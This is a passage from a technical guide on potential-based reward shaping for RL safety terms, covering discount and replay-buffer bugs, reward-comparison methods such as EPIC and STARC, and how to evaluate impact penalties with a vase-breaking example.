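Clipping changes the −2.7 for breaking the vase to −1, and the 13 for reaching the goal, which includes the refund of 3, to 1. This removes the refund, so the potential now protects the vase. A designer who saw only the trained agent would attribute the vase's protection to the safety term, but raising the clipping limit far enough would remove that protection.

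The discounts can become mismatched if someone changes γ in the learner's settings but not in the code that computes the shaping term. If the learner uses γ and the shaping term uses g, each move has an error of (g − γ)Φ(s'). A difference of 0.005 can double the total shaping reward. With γ = 0.995 and g = 0.99, an agent that stays forever in a state with potential Φ receives −0.01Φ per move, for a discounted total of −2Φ instead of −Φ. The learner and the shaping code should read the discount from the same setting. The log also has to use the learner's γ, because a sum computed with g would look correct and hide the fault.

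### Stored moves and old potentials

When a learner trains on transitions sampled at random from a replay buffer, and the potential has changed since they were stored, the damaging fault is to update the potential of the state the agent entered but not that of the state it left.

Suppose the potential of a broken vase has changed from −1 to −3. For the stored move that breaks the vase, the program recomputes the arrival term with the new potential and subtracts 2.7. For the next move, it uses the old potential for the departure term and adds back only 1, which is 0.9 when discounted to the start. The short route's return therefore falls from 9 to 7.2, just below the long route's 7.29, so this fault also makes the agent spare the vase.

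A reviewer can't find the problem in the episode log if the program writes the log as the agent moves. The reviewer should take pairs of consecutive moves from the buffer and check that the potential used for the state reached by the first move equals the potential used for that state at the start of the second. For learners that add up rewards over several moves, the reviewer should make the same check within each group of moves.

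Bahrpeyma separates three properties that a designer may want: matching potentials, faithful records of past rewards, and a stable target for the learner. Storing both potentials with each move gives the first two, but a sample still mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Recomputing both potentials with the current version loses the original rewards, and the target still moves at each revision. Revising the potential rarely and emptying the buffer each time nearly achieves all three, but discards data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works best.

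A final training test can catch faults that nobody thought to look for. Bahrpeyma recommends supplying a deliberately misleading signal, which the reviewer can do in the small version by reversing the sign of the potential and training again. Learning may be much slower, but an agent that converges to an optimal policy should have the same task return as before.

### Compare rewards after removing the potential

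Two rewards can differ on every move and still be equivalent. To compare them, Gleave and colleagues first convert each to a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by a potential. Their method is called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Let m(s) be the average reward for moving from s to a state drawn at random, using a random action, and let M be the average of m over random states. The standard form is

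C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

The averages contain the potential with the opposite sign, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms. A distance of 0 means the forms agree up to scale, and 1 means they are opposites.

Jenner and colleagues use a different standard form, the remainder described earlier, which they call divergence-free. At each state, the weighted sum of rewards on outgoing moves must equal γ times the weighted sum on incoming moves. A program finds the one potential difference whose subtraction satisfies this condition, and subtracts it. The calculation includes only moves that can happen.

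A world with one vase and two states, whole and broken, is enough to compare the methods. The table uses γ = 0.9 and equal weights. The potential is −3 while the vase is broken, and the plain penalty for breaking it is 3.

| Move | Potential-based term | Its standard form, either method | Plain penalty | Its EPIC form | Its divergence-free form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase stays whole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.825 | 0.165 |
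| Vase breaks | −2.7 | 0 | −3 | −0.825 | −0.016 |
| Vase stays broken | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | −0.148 |
| Vase mends itself (impossible) | 3 | 0 in EPIC | 0 | −0.675 | not used |

The potential-based term disappears completely, so it consists only of potential shaping. The plain penalty leaves a remainder, which in the divergence-free form is roughly a small reward for every move with the vase whole and a small penalty for every move with it broken. Over an endless run, the discounted remainder totals 1.65 if the agent keeps the vase whole and −1.35 if it breaks the vase at once. The difference is 3, the size of the original penalty, and the EPIC form gives the same difference.

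To check whether the safety term is large enough to change how policies rank, the reviewer can make it the only reward and subtract the worst policy's return from the best policy's. The difference is 0 for the potential and 3 for the penalty. The term can reverse the order of two policies only if this difference exceeds the gap in their task returns. At the fork that gap is 1.71, so a penalty of 3 can reverse the order, but a penalty of 1 can't.

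An EPIC distance of 0 between the rewards with and without the safety term shows that the term leaves the ranking unchanged, but not that the term is a potential. Suppose the task reward in the two-state world is 1.71 for breaking the vase. Adding the potential leaves the distance at 0. Adding a penalty of 1 does too, because breaking the vase is still worth 0.71 and only the scale has changed. Adding a penalty of 3 gives a distance of 1, because the preference reverses.

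### When the comparison uses samples

In larger tasks, a program has to use sampled moves to estimate the distance between two rewards, and the sample may hardly ever reach the states where a safety term matters. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a reward that was correct everywhere except near a rarely visited spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Agents trained on it had a return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when the sample came from an expert, but 0.397 when the sample mixed expert and random behaviour. A sample used to check a safety term therefore has to include the accidents that the term is supposed to prevent.

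EPIC also needs rewards for moves that can't happen, such as a vase mending itself. Jenner and colleagues object that this can make the distance unreasonably large. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that if the safety term is a trained network, its output on such moves may be inaccurate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their alternative to EPIC adds further averages to the standard form to reduce errors from the missing moves.

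*STARC* describes a method that doesn't require evaluating the reward on impossible moves. The program computes the values V of any fixed policy under the reward, adds γV(s') − V(s) to the reward for each move, and averages the sum over the action's possible outcomes. For a potential-based term, V is −Φ, so the result is zero. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards, distances based on these adjusted rewards had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

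Sampling noise can make a safety term that is only potential-based shaping look like more than that. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and the same reward with random potential-based shaping, although the true distance was 0. The estimated distance to a reward with a second target was 1.26. The reviewer should also measure the distance produced by shaping with a known potential, and treat the safety term as more than shaping only if its distance is clearly larger.

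### When the term is meant to change behaviour

An impact penalty should fail the invariance checks. Solving the small task exactly should then show that the penalty changes the optimal policy from one that does the harm to one that avoids it and still does the job. After that, the designer has to test whether trained agents behave the same way, using several training runs per condition and the same tuning effort for each.

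| Report separately | Compare with | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task return, excluding the safety term | An agent with no safety term | Counting an agent that has stopped working as safe |
| Side effects after training | An agent with no safety term, and doing nothing | Calling an agent safe because it does less damage than a very destructive one |
| Harm during training, per episode and per step | Success rates at the same stage | Crediting the term when the agent has simply failed to learn |
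| All three in changed conditions | The same agents under training conditions | Missing a benefit or a failure that appears only after deployment |
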